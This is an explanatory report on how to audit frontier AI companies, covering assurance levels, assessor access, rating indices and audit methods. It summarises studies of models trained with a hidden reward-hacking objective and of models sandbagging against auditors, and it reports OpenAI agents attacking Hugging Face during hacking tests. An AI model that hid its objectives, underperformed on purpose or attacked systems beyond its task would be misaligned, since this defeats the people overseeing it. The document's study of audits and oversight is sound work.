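| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
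| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several audit teams with full access, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor should word its conclusion differently at each assurance level. For AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues give the example of a three-week evaluation that "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that it reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its own release procedure for one deployment.

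The authors describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. An AAL-2 audit by six people over four months would take 24 person-months, so $1 million would pay about $42,000 per person-month, before any computing costs. That rate is plausible for scarce specialists, but it leaves little for subcontractors in fields such as biology and network security.

The paper recommends at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. Six of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all now have agreements with OpenAI. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but a buyer should still ask what the extra assurance is worth in each case.

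The date for AAL-2 has passed and was probably missed. AAL-2 requires months, but METR's pilot at four companies covered one month, and its exercise with Redwood at OpenAI lasted three weeks. METR then spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That is closer, but METR studied how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not the company's safeguards as a whole. Brundage and colleagues also made the date depend on standard methods, and in November OpenAI still said that embedded assessments had no standards. A company may have commissioned an AAL-2 audit without announcing it. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, which assumed large investments soon after January 2026, now look optimistic.

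### How much access matters

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need deeper access. An auditor with the weights can calculate which inputs are likely to provoke harmful behaviour, retrain the model to see what it can do without safeguards, and look inside it for explanations. They also wanted auditors to see how the developer built the model, including its training data and internal test results. They based their argument mainly on what each technique makes possible, and didn't run an experiment to count how many more problems auditors find with better access. Casper also helped propose the assurance levels.

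Marks and colleagues came closer to such an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the scoring system that rewards a model for good answers during training, an objective it wouldn't readily admit to. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, because documents in its training data had described the scoring system as favouring chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and didn't discover the objective.

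Because the researchers had planted the fault, they could tell which teams had succeeded. But only one team had limited access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show what they would have achieved with the weights alone. The training data may have helped a great deal, since it contained documents about the flaws. A real company's data is unlikely to include such documents.

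Access doesn't always let auditors detect deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare a set of models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and asked a second team to identify those models. The second team could examine the models' internals but couldn't reliably tell which ones were underperforming. Training a model on a correct demonstration brought out its hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who relied on this method would raise false alarms.

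METR's work at Anthropic shows what access can change. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR also had results from unreleased models, which raised the estimate to 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference could be noise. The internal data may matter more for ruling out other explanations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the improvement to a single jump with one model, and that the newer internal results make this hard to believe.

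### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic models pose very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR read the report as Anthropic first supplied it, additional non-public material, and some confidential information from a previous review.

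Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the size of the sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results.

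METR's most important criticism, which required an understanding of the subject, was that Anthropic's reasoning left out part of the risk. Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it, and that this could be dangerous too.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This included METR's own test results and a lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, though the lack of reports is weak evidence because a company that had automated its research might not announce it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, and the later evidence couldn't have supported the decision to release the model. A reader who saw only METR's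 conclusion would miss its finding that Anthropic hadn't shown the risk was very low.

METR couldn't fix the survey from outside, because no reviewer can supply the answers of people the company didn't ask. It recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. Its review also left out Anthropic's most capable models. The argument it reviewed covered models only up to Opus 4.6, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company had models of its more powerful Mythos class in February, in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

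The criticism about speed looks well founded in hindsight. In its November report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, which it also called a very uncertain estimate. This time it had much more evidence than a survey, including data on training, computing and unreleased models. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

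Yet outsiders can check little of the November report. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, according to Infobae. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to rely on METR's judgement. A second auditor with access to the unredacted report could check the work without publishing the secrets.

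Anthropic doesn't always get outside reviews of its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request one, but hadn't done so for the August 2026 report when thezvi (2026) discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's November agreements are the most detailed public example of a company setting the terms for several assessors at once. The table draws on the announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on the account in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

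| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, whether models have tried to, and whether OpenAI could detect it | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for security, technical or trade-secret reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | It covers one training run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under discussion |
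| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

The METR and Apollo audits are expert assessments rather than checklists. Within the one training run it examines, METR sets its own priorities and chooses which searches and experiments to do. Apollo will look at how models behaved in ordinary internal use as well as in tests, which should help if models behave differently when they detect a test.

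Apollo's publication terms are also better than those of the summer exercise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for what employees tell Apollo is stricter, because Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

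Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but these terms fall well short of that. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can talk substantively. This could easily deter employees from reporting problems with their own teams. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

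Together, the four agreements still leave out much of what a company-wide audit would cover. On the published descriptions, nobody will account for OpenAI's computing, test the safeguards against customers who want to build weapons, or examine whether a thief could steal the weights. As thezvi points out, nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments either. Transluce may come closest, because OpenAI intends to use a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 to give it information about how test results affect release decisions.

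Brundage and colleagues also want a lead auditor who coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the overall conclusion, but the published descriptions don't include one. Without a lead auditor, four reports could all be favourable even though nobody had examined a particular activity. For example, Apollo might have noticed how the agents behaved in hacking tests like those that led to the Hugging Face attack, but none of the published descriptions includes checking whether a test environment is secure.

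METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour at a developer, including an analysis of internal incidents, and used the Hugging Face attack as its example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope it agreed with METR is "less expansive" than that proposal.

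## Combining a checklist with expert judgement, and reading the report

Experts have weaknesses too. They disagree with each other, tend to focus most on the subjects they know best, and forget routine steps, as the surgical teams did. If each expert asks different questions, nobody can compare the companies. A checklist can correct some of this, so most buyers will want both methods. They will then have to decide which questions to fix in advance and which to leave to the experts.

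### Seven experts and nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, regularly asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven specialists in AI research and policy then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators however they liked. The Institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A+ is 4.3), and Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

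The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed. An average of 2.0 in a domain could come from three Cs, or from an A, a C and an F. The December 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) required only three reviewers for a domain grade, so one unusual opinion could change the grade a lot.

In the published comments, reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which disclose very little about how they treat employees who report safety problems. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. Both reactions are reasonable, but they could lead to different grades for the same lack of evidence. The Future of Life Institute could have prevented this with a fixed rule for missing evidence, even if it left everything else to the panel. The July 2025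 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) acknowledged that letting reviewers choose the weights "may introduce inconsistencies".

Changes in scores over time are also hard to interpret. Between the last two editions, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which the latest edition lists as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Over the same period, two reviewers left, one joined, and the Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work. Those changes could easily account for the 0.03 drop.

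Larger changes in score may partly reflect how much a company discloses. Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Meta answered the Institute's survey this time after ignoring the previous one, while xAI did the opposite, and answering the survey is one of the indicators. The panel also had better reasons to change its assessments, because Meta published a fuller safety framework and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of minors.

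### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used a much more rigid method. It scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept. Each score runs from 0 to 100 percent, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will".

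Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. These scores are for older documents, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The criteria are also deliberately demanding, so 34 percent doesn't mean Anthropic does a third of what it should.

Fixed criteria let readers calculate how high a company could score by copying its competitors. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 percent, three times the median. A panel's letter grades don't allow this calculation, because nobody knows which indicators produced them. Stelling and colleagues also published a quotation and their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a score it dislikes.

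Even with the checklist, people had to judge whether a paragraph addressed a criterion "partially" (25 percent) or "moderately" (50 percent). One researcher usually scored first, two others reviewed the results, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. That probably improved the scores, but it left no measure of how often people working separately would have agreed. The paper also discloses a possible conflict of interest. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

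Different methods can also produce different rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. The Future of Life Institute's panel also rated Google DeepMind above Meta. The rankings differ because Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, and Meta's were more explicit about how a disaster might happen and what the company would monitor. The other raters also counted things like research and test results. A buyer can therefore use the Stelling scores to compare how firm the companies' promises are, but not to judge which company is safer.

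### What public documents can show

Both ratings rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. Public documents can show whether a company made a promise, how firm it was, and whether a later version weakened it. Occasionally they show that a company broke a promise. xAI, for example, committed to sharing its evaluation results, and anybody could see that it then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. But outsiders can't check whether a company keeps a promise to restrict access to its model weights. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute doesn't try to assess the security of the weights. It also assumes that companies' official reports are truthful.

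The limits became obvious soon after the Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. OpenAI got a C+ for risk assessment, and the Institute considered it the leader in that domain because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. Five weeks after the June 3 cutoff, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The panel had no reason to suspect from the public evidence that the hacking evaluations lacked monitoring.

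Still, the panel came closer to anticipating the attack than the grade suggests. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the Institute's report recommended evaluating the risks of internal use before it began. That was sensible advice about models that the public never sees, though it didn't predict the attack. A reader couldn't have learned any of this from the C+ alone, so anyone using a rating should read the comments as well.

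### Rigid standards and lenient auditors

If the standards for an audit are too rigid, the auditor collects documents and stops thinking. If they are too loose, the company can shop for an auditor whose opinions suit it. Brundage and colleagues worry about both, and propose standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping.

Suppose that, of five qualified firms, four would judge a company's monitoring system inadequate and one would approve it. If the company can choose its auditor, it only has to find the one that would approve, even if everyone is honest. A fixed checklist can require all five firms to report the same facts, such as how many staged attacks the system missed, though it can't make the lenient firm change its opinion. Readers could then see that this firm had approved a system that missed, say, 30 out of 100 attacks.

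Apollo Research argues that compliance audits, which check a company against set requirements, suit areas with settled standards. Frontier AI has few such standards, but some of a company's work is ordinary computer security or record-keeping, where the right practice is well known. An audit can therefore check that work against fixed requirements and rely on expert judgement for the rest.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to combine a checklist with expert judgement. Its rubric has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete, and the grader gives each criterion a grade from A to F. Everyone has to consider the same subjects, but each grader decides how good the company's answer is. A biologist using the rubric couldn't skip governance, but could still be too easily impressed by the company's answer on it.

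### Which questions to fix in advance

A question belongs on the checklist if its right answer is known, that answer will still be right next year, and records can prove the company's answer. The question of whether the company promptly closes former employees' accounts meets all three conditions. A pass mark on a particular hacking test doesn't, because tests quickly become too easy for new models. The records should also come from a source that the people being audited can't edit. Since the Hugging Face attack, that source should be one that AI agents can't edit either.

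Specialists should decide whether a safeguard is strong enough, whether there is a danger nobody has listed, and whether parts that are safe separately are also safe together. Many subjects need both a checklist and expert judgement, as the table shows.

| Subject | Fixed check | Left to specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees | Compare the dates people left with the dates their accounts closed | Nothing, unless the records conflict |
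| Outside testing | Compare the contract with the access log: which model, and how many days | Whether anyone could test the model properly in that time |
| Staff concerns | Check the date of each report and each reply | Whether staff trust the system enough to use it |
| Biological weapons | Check when the company set its danger threshold | Whether the threshold gives enough warning |
| Groups of agents | List every place where agents can exchange messages | What the agents could do together |
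| Unlisted risks | Check who looked for new risks this year, and for how long | Whether they looked in sensible places |

The row on staff concerns needs a specialist because a company with a good policy can still behave badly, and an auditor who only reads the policy would miss that. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from disparaging it.

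The last row shows that a fixed list can require open-ended work. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored above 10 percent for a process to identify new kinds of risk. Although a checklist can't list risks that nobody has thought of, assessors can use it to find out whether a company is looking for them.

One way to decide whether a borderline item belongs on the published checklist is to ask what the company would do if it knew about the item in advance. If it expects a check on former employees' accounts, it will close the accounts, which is the purpose of the check, so items like this can be published. But if it knows the exact questions in a dangerous-capability test, it can train the model to do badly on them, which makes the result worthless. The auditor should choose such questions and keep them secret.

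A checklist made the auditors in Asare and Wright's experiment less worried about fraud, so specialists should probably write down their main worries before they open the checklist. They can then use it to catch anything they forgot. Nobody has tested this order at an AI company, but it adds almost no work.

The auditor shouldn't average the checklist results and the expert judgements into one score. The Future of Life Institute's overall grade of C+ for Anthropic included a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. Averaging may be fine for a public ranking. In an audit, excellent record-keeping shouldn't compensate for a monitor that doesn't work, so the report should state any serious failure separately.

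### Rewriting a poor question

"Does the company restrict access to its model weights?" is a poor question, because every company can truthfully answer "yes". A better version would be:

"List every account that could copy the newest model's weights on March 31, including those that belong to contractors or software. For each, give the owner, the person who approved the access, the reason, and the date of last use."

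The company should export this list of accounts directly from the system that controls access, while the auditor watches. A list typed from memory will leave out forgotten accounts, which the auditor most wants to find. The auditor can then pick 20 accounts at random and ask each owner whether they still need the account.

Suppose the list has 340 accounts with access to the model weights, of which 60 have been idle for six months and four have no known owner. A junior auditor can count those and compare the totals with last year's. A security specialist has to decide whether the other 276 are too many, and whether someone could copy the weights without using any of these accounts. A question that asks for such a list takes much longer to answer than a yes/no question, so a template with 20 questions of this kind may be more useful than one with 200 yes/no boxes.

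### Estimating how many gaps the auditors missed

If two teams audit the same company separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose team A finds 12 safety gaps and team B finds 10, and 6 of the gaps are on both lists. Team B has found 6 of team A's 12, or half. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 10 gaps are half of all those that exist, so the total is 20. In general:

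estimated total = (gaps A found × gaps B found) / gaps both found = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different gaps, so about 4 remain unfound.

Now suppose both teams use the same template, so they look in the same places. They again find 12 and 10 gaps, but 9 are on both lists. The estimate is 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13, and the teams have found 13 distinct gaps, so they would conclude that they had found them all. If the company really has 20 gaps, they have missed 7, which is more than before, and they couldn't tell this from the estimate. The second team therefore shouldn't see the first team's template or findings.

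The calculation depends on several assumptions, and each can fail in a particular direction:

- **The teams work independently.** If they share a list, a training course or a talkative contact at the company, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.
- **The gaps are about equally easy to find.** They won't be. Suppose there are 10 easy gaps, which each team has a 90 percent chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, with a 10 percent chance. Each team will find about 10, with about 8 in common, for an estimate of 12. The teams have really missed about 8.
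- **Both teams cover the same ground.** If one examines network security and the other biology, they will have almost nothing in common and the estimate will be absurdly high.
- **The findings are real.** If team B adds four false alarms to its 10 genuine gaps, the estimate rises from 20 to 28.
- **Nothing changes between the audits.** If the company fixes team A's findings before team B arrives, team B can't find them again.

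Somebody also has to decide whether two findings describe the same gap. If team A reports "alerts go unanswered at night" and team B reports "too few staff on call", these may be one gap or two. With such small numbers, that decision changes the estimate a lot. An overlap of 5 gives an estimate of 24, and an overlap of 7 gives 17. Even if every assumption holds, a rough 95 percent range for the example runs from 16, the number already found, to about 25.

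The first two problems are the most likely, and both make the estimate too low. Readers should therefore usually take an estimate of 4 missed gaps to mean "at least 4". An estimate of zero is very weak evidence that the auditors found everything.

A second full audit would be expensive, so a buyer could ask a second team to repeat only the most important part, such as the monitoring of AI agents. A cheaper option is for members of one team to work separately and compare their notes before they discuss anything. They will probably think too much alike for the overlap in their findings to give an accurate estimate of the total number of problems, but if they still have few findings in common, there are almost certainly more problems to find.

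### Planting faults

The buyer can also plant some faults before the audit and count how many the auditors find. Suppose the buyer plants 10, and the auditors find 7 along with 14 real gaps. If the real gaps are as easy to find as the planted faults, the auditors have found 70 percent of those too. There are then 14 / 0.7 = 20 real gaps in total, and 6 are still unfound. The arithmetic is the same as for two teams, except that the buyer knows everything on one of the lists.

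Planted faults can show whether auditors who share a template miss problems outside it. The buyer could plant five faults that the template covers and five that it doesn't. If the auditors find all of the first five but only two of the others, the overall detection rate of 70 percent is misleading, and the buyer should worry about anything the template doesn't cover.

The faults mustn't endanger anyone. Switching off a real filter to see whether an auditor notices would be reckless, but the buyer can plant faults in copies instead. For example, the auditors might receive a release file with a test report for the wrong model version, or examine a duplicate of the monitoring system that reads only one action in ten. One or two trusted people at the company would have to help, and they should give a sealed list of the faults to someone outside the audit team. Afterwards they must remove every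 fault and check that none remain.

Planted faults are hard to make realistic. People tend to invent faults they would know how to find, so the auditors' score will probably be too high. Basing planted faults on real ones from past incidents works better, provided the auditors don't recognise them. Auditors may also search harder if they know somebody is testing them. The contract can state that any audit may contain planted faults, so that auditors always expect some.

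The buyer could add a few arrangements that look wrong but are sound, such as an unusual approval procedure. Without them, an auditor could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

Researchers have already planted faults in individual models. Marks and colleagues, for example, gave a model a hidden objective. Planting faults in a company's records and procedures would test the rest of the audit in the same way.

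### Questions for the finished report

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of how auditors carried out an evaluation. The summary covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also includes the reasons for the auditors' choices, their assumptions, the limitations of the work, and the events that would make the findings obsolete.

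The table turns these subjects into seven questions, with a separate one about who could edit the report. The last column applies them to the July 2026 index, which is a rating, not an audit, and is based mostly on public evidence.

| Question | What to look for | The 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work? | Relevant expertise, past work, and who chose and paid them | Seven named reviewers, whom the Institute chose for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest |
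| What did they examine? | Exact models, versions and activities | Safety practices at nine companies |
| What access did they have? | Systems, records, people and days | Public documents, and survey answers from five companies |
| What methods did they use? | Enough detail for someone else to repeat the work | Letter grades with no fixed weights; individual grades are secret |
| What did they leave out? | Subjects they skipped and anything the company refused to show | Security of model weights, among others |
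| Who could edit the report? | Who could remove text, and whether the removals affect the conclusions | The published method gives companies no say over grades |
| When does it expire? | Particular events, as well as a date | No stated events; a new edition comes out about twice a year |

It makes sense to read the answers about access and exclusions before the conclusion. A finding of no serious problems is much stronger evidence if the auditors spent four months examining the company's logs than if they spent a week using its chatbot.

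Good answers to a checklist don't prove that an evaluation was good. Staufer and colleagues score only how thoroughly a report describes the process, so a report that admits nobody reviewed it, and explains why, would get full marks for that item. But reports often leave answers out. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025, many of them by the developers, giving each subject 0, 1 or 2 points. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators examined and 1.15 for how they examined it. The average for access and resources was 0.35. Thirteen reports gave no information on that subject, and 17 gave none on how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

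## Choosing auditors: what the team must know and how to check it

In Nielsen's telephone experiment, evaluators needed to know about telephones as well as interfaces. Auditing an AI company involves far more subjects than evaluating a bank's telephone line, and nobody is an expert in all of them. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to draw on deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. The table divides the work into slightly narrower areas.

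| Knowledge | A gap it helps the team find | What a team without it might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | A hacking test that a model can pass by cheating | The score |
| Machine-learning engineering | The company tested one saved version of a model and released another | A test report with the right model name on it |
| Information security | A contractor's forgotten account that can still copy the weights | A policy that restricts access |
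| Specialist hazards, such as biology | A test of textbook knowledge that says little about making a pathogen | A low score on a test called "biological risk" |
| Safety engineering | Two safeguards that fail for the same reason | A list with two safeguards on it |
| Organisational investigation | Night staff who see alerts but can't stop a run | An organisation chart |
| Audit method | Missing test reports among the files the company didn't send | Twenty tidy files the company picked itself |

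Safety engineering is probably the easiest of these to forget, because AI companies employ few people from aviation or nuclear power. Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of harmful requests and a separate monitor also misses 5 percent. If their failures are independent, one harmful request in 400 gets past both. If both use the same AI model to recognise harm, they may miss the same requests, and as many as one in 20 gets through. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in either case, so someone has to ask what the two have in common.

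The Hugging Face attack involved problems in several of these subjects: reduced safeguards, a weak test environment and an alert that didn't stop the evaluation. A model evaluator, a security tester and an investigator might each have found one of those problems and considered it tolerable.

Some audits also need social scientists. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of auditing in nine industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, matches them to the study of AI's effects on users and society. An audit team needs them if it examines whether people become dependent on a chatbot, but not if it examines only weapons and hacking.

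People who know two of the subjects are especially useful. A virologist who has spent a year testing language models may well contribute more to an audit than a virologist and a programmer who can't understand each other's work.

### Why an AI researcher or an accountant isn't enough

Suppose a company claims that its filter blocks 95 percent of requests for help with a weapon, and that it tests the filter before every release. An AI researcher would probably notice that all the test requests were blunt and in English, and could write harder ones, but might read only the five test reports the company sent. An accountant would ask for a complete list of releases, draw a sample and discover that two releases had no report, but would be much less likely to see that the test requests were too easy.

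Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, says AI audits must verify judgements about catastrophic risk and show that safeguards work, which distinguishes them from the financial, cybersecurity and privacy audits its clients already know. Financial auditors also make difficult judgements, such as whether borrowers will repay a bank's loans. But they can compare a loan with thousands of earlier ones, and nobody has a comparable record of AI safeguards.

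Job titles are only a rough guide to what someone can do. METR's staff are AI researchers, but their criticisms of Anthropic's survey would have satisfied a good financial auditor.

Most audits will therefore need a lead auditor who hires specialists as subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large professional services firm could do this through "flow-down" agreements, which extend the main contract's duties, such as confidentiality, to each subcontractor. Alternatively, several organisations could form a consortium. In either case, one lead auditor has to answer for the whole audit, because it can otherwise easily become unclear who is responsible.

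The lead auditor's hardest job is to find the problems that no specialist is checking for. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that hires network testers under a separate contract. The testers may look for ways to steal files, while the AI specialists examine how the finished model behaves. Both teams may fail to check whether someone could slip harmful examples into the training data. The lead auditor needs to see the testers' findings to notice this, and asking each specialist what they assumed somebody else had checked would help.

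A lead auditor can also become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. The lead should be able to explain why the biologist believes a test result and what would change the biologist's mind, but doesn't need to be able to repeat the test. A lead who only compiles the specialists' summaries does little better than QinetiQ, which signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading any of the reports.

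### The candidates

No kind of organisation has all the necessary knowledge. The table describes typical strengths and weaknesses, and a particular firm may differ.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Access | Capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Controls, sampling, evidence | Whatever the contract or the law provides; they handle confidential files routinely | Large | They have to bring in most of the AI knowledge |
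| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Model behaviour, tests, monitoring of agents | Sometimes deep, but negotiated with each company | Small | They have less practice in auditing a whole company's compliance |
| Security testers | Networks, accounts, break-ins | Usually the systems the client names | Fairly large | They may not know how language models fail |
| Certification bodies | Management systems and procedures | Records and interviews, usually a sample | Large for routine work | They check whether a process exists more than whether a safeguard is strong enough |
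| Government institutes | Whatever specialists they can recruit | Potentially legal powers and security clearances | Slow to expand | A private buyer can't simply hire one |
| Internal audit | The company's own products and people | Unrestricted, at least in principle | Available all year | It belongs to the company |

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, expect the large accounting firms to hire technical people without much trouble, but to find it harder to fit those people's expertise into a method that satisfies auditing standards. Both helped found an AI assurance company that could compete for the work, but their point seems right. An accounting firm needs a rule for what the partner leading the audit does when its own biologist says a test is worthless and the client's biologist disagrees.

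Stein and colleagues studied industries including aviation, medical software and company accounts to consider which auditing work governments should do. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, and only a few companies needed auditing. Private auditors did more where there was a lot to audit and the potential harm was smaller, as with radio devices.

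On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments, or experts they appoint, take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals and concern critical risks, such as risks to national security. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and most aspects of security, and run standard tests through a model's ordinary interface.

The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure who does it better. Governments may inspect nuclear plants for historical reasons, or because the public wouldn't accept anyone else. The proposed division could also create a gap between specialists. If a government team sees how a model behaves without safeguards and a private firm reads the minutes of the release meeting, somebody still has to check whether the people at that meeting knew about the behaviour.

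Governments would need many more auditing staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds, and that collecting evidence on a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people. They scaled these figures, which they call rough, to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The industry has grown a great deal since.

### What internal audit can add

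A company's internal audit department checks its controls and reports to the board, so that it doesn't depend on the managers it examines. Large companies in other industries routinely have one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking frontier developers' governance and controls across the whole company.

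Audits can examine a company's models, the systems around them, or its governance. Model audits need scarce specialists, can delay releases and soon become outdated, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logs and incident response, stay valid for longer, and ordinary computer and security auditors already have many of the skills. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid the longest. A company starting from nothing could therefore begin with its systems and governance while it looks for people who can examine its models.

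An internal team is also present between outside audits. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, or about three releases between annual audits. For each release, the internal team could check that the company tested the version it released. The outside auditor could then re-check a sample of that work instead of starting again.

A company can staff its audit department itself, outsource it, or employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement for its flexibility, since the chief can see everything and show each specialist only what they need. For example, a biologist could review a dangerous-capability test without learning how the company trained the model.

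Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to reassure outsiders by itself. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett's earlier concern that internal auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founder. Reporting to the board won't help much if the board does whatever the founder wants. A buyer could ask when the internal audit department last delayed something the chief executive wanted.

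### What the rules require of an auditor

The Illinois Act's audit clause takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including "experience employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as a requirement for the auditor to have the technical expertise. The Act's wording is looser, so an accounting firm that once hired such an expert could arguably qualify even if the expert plays no part in the audit. The clause doesn't mention biology or computer security, or specify how much experience is enough.

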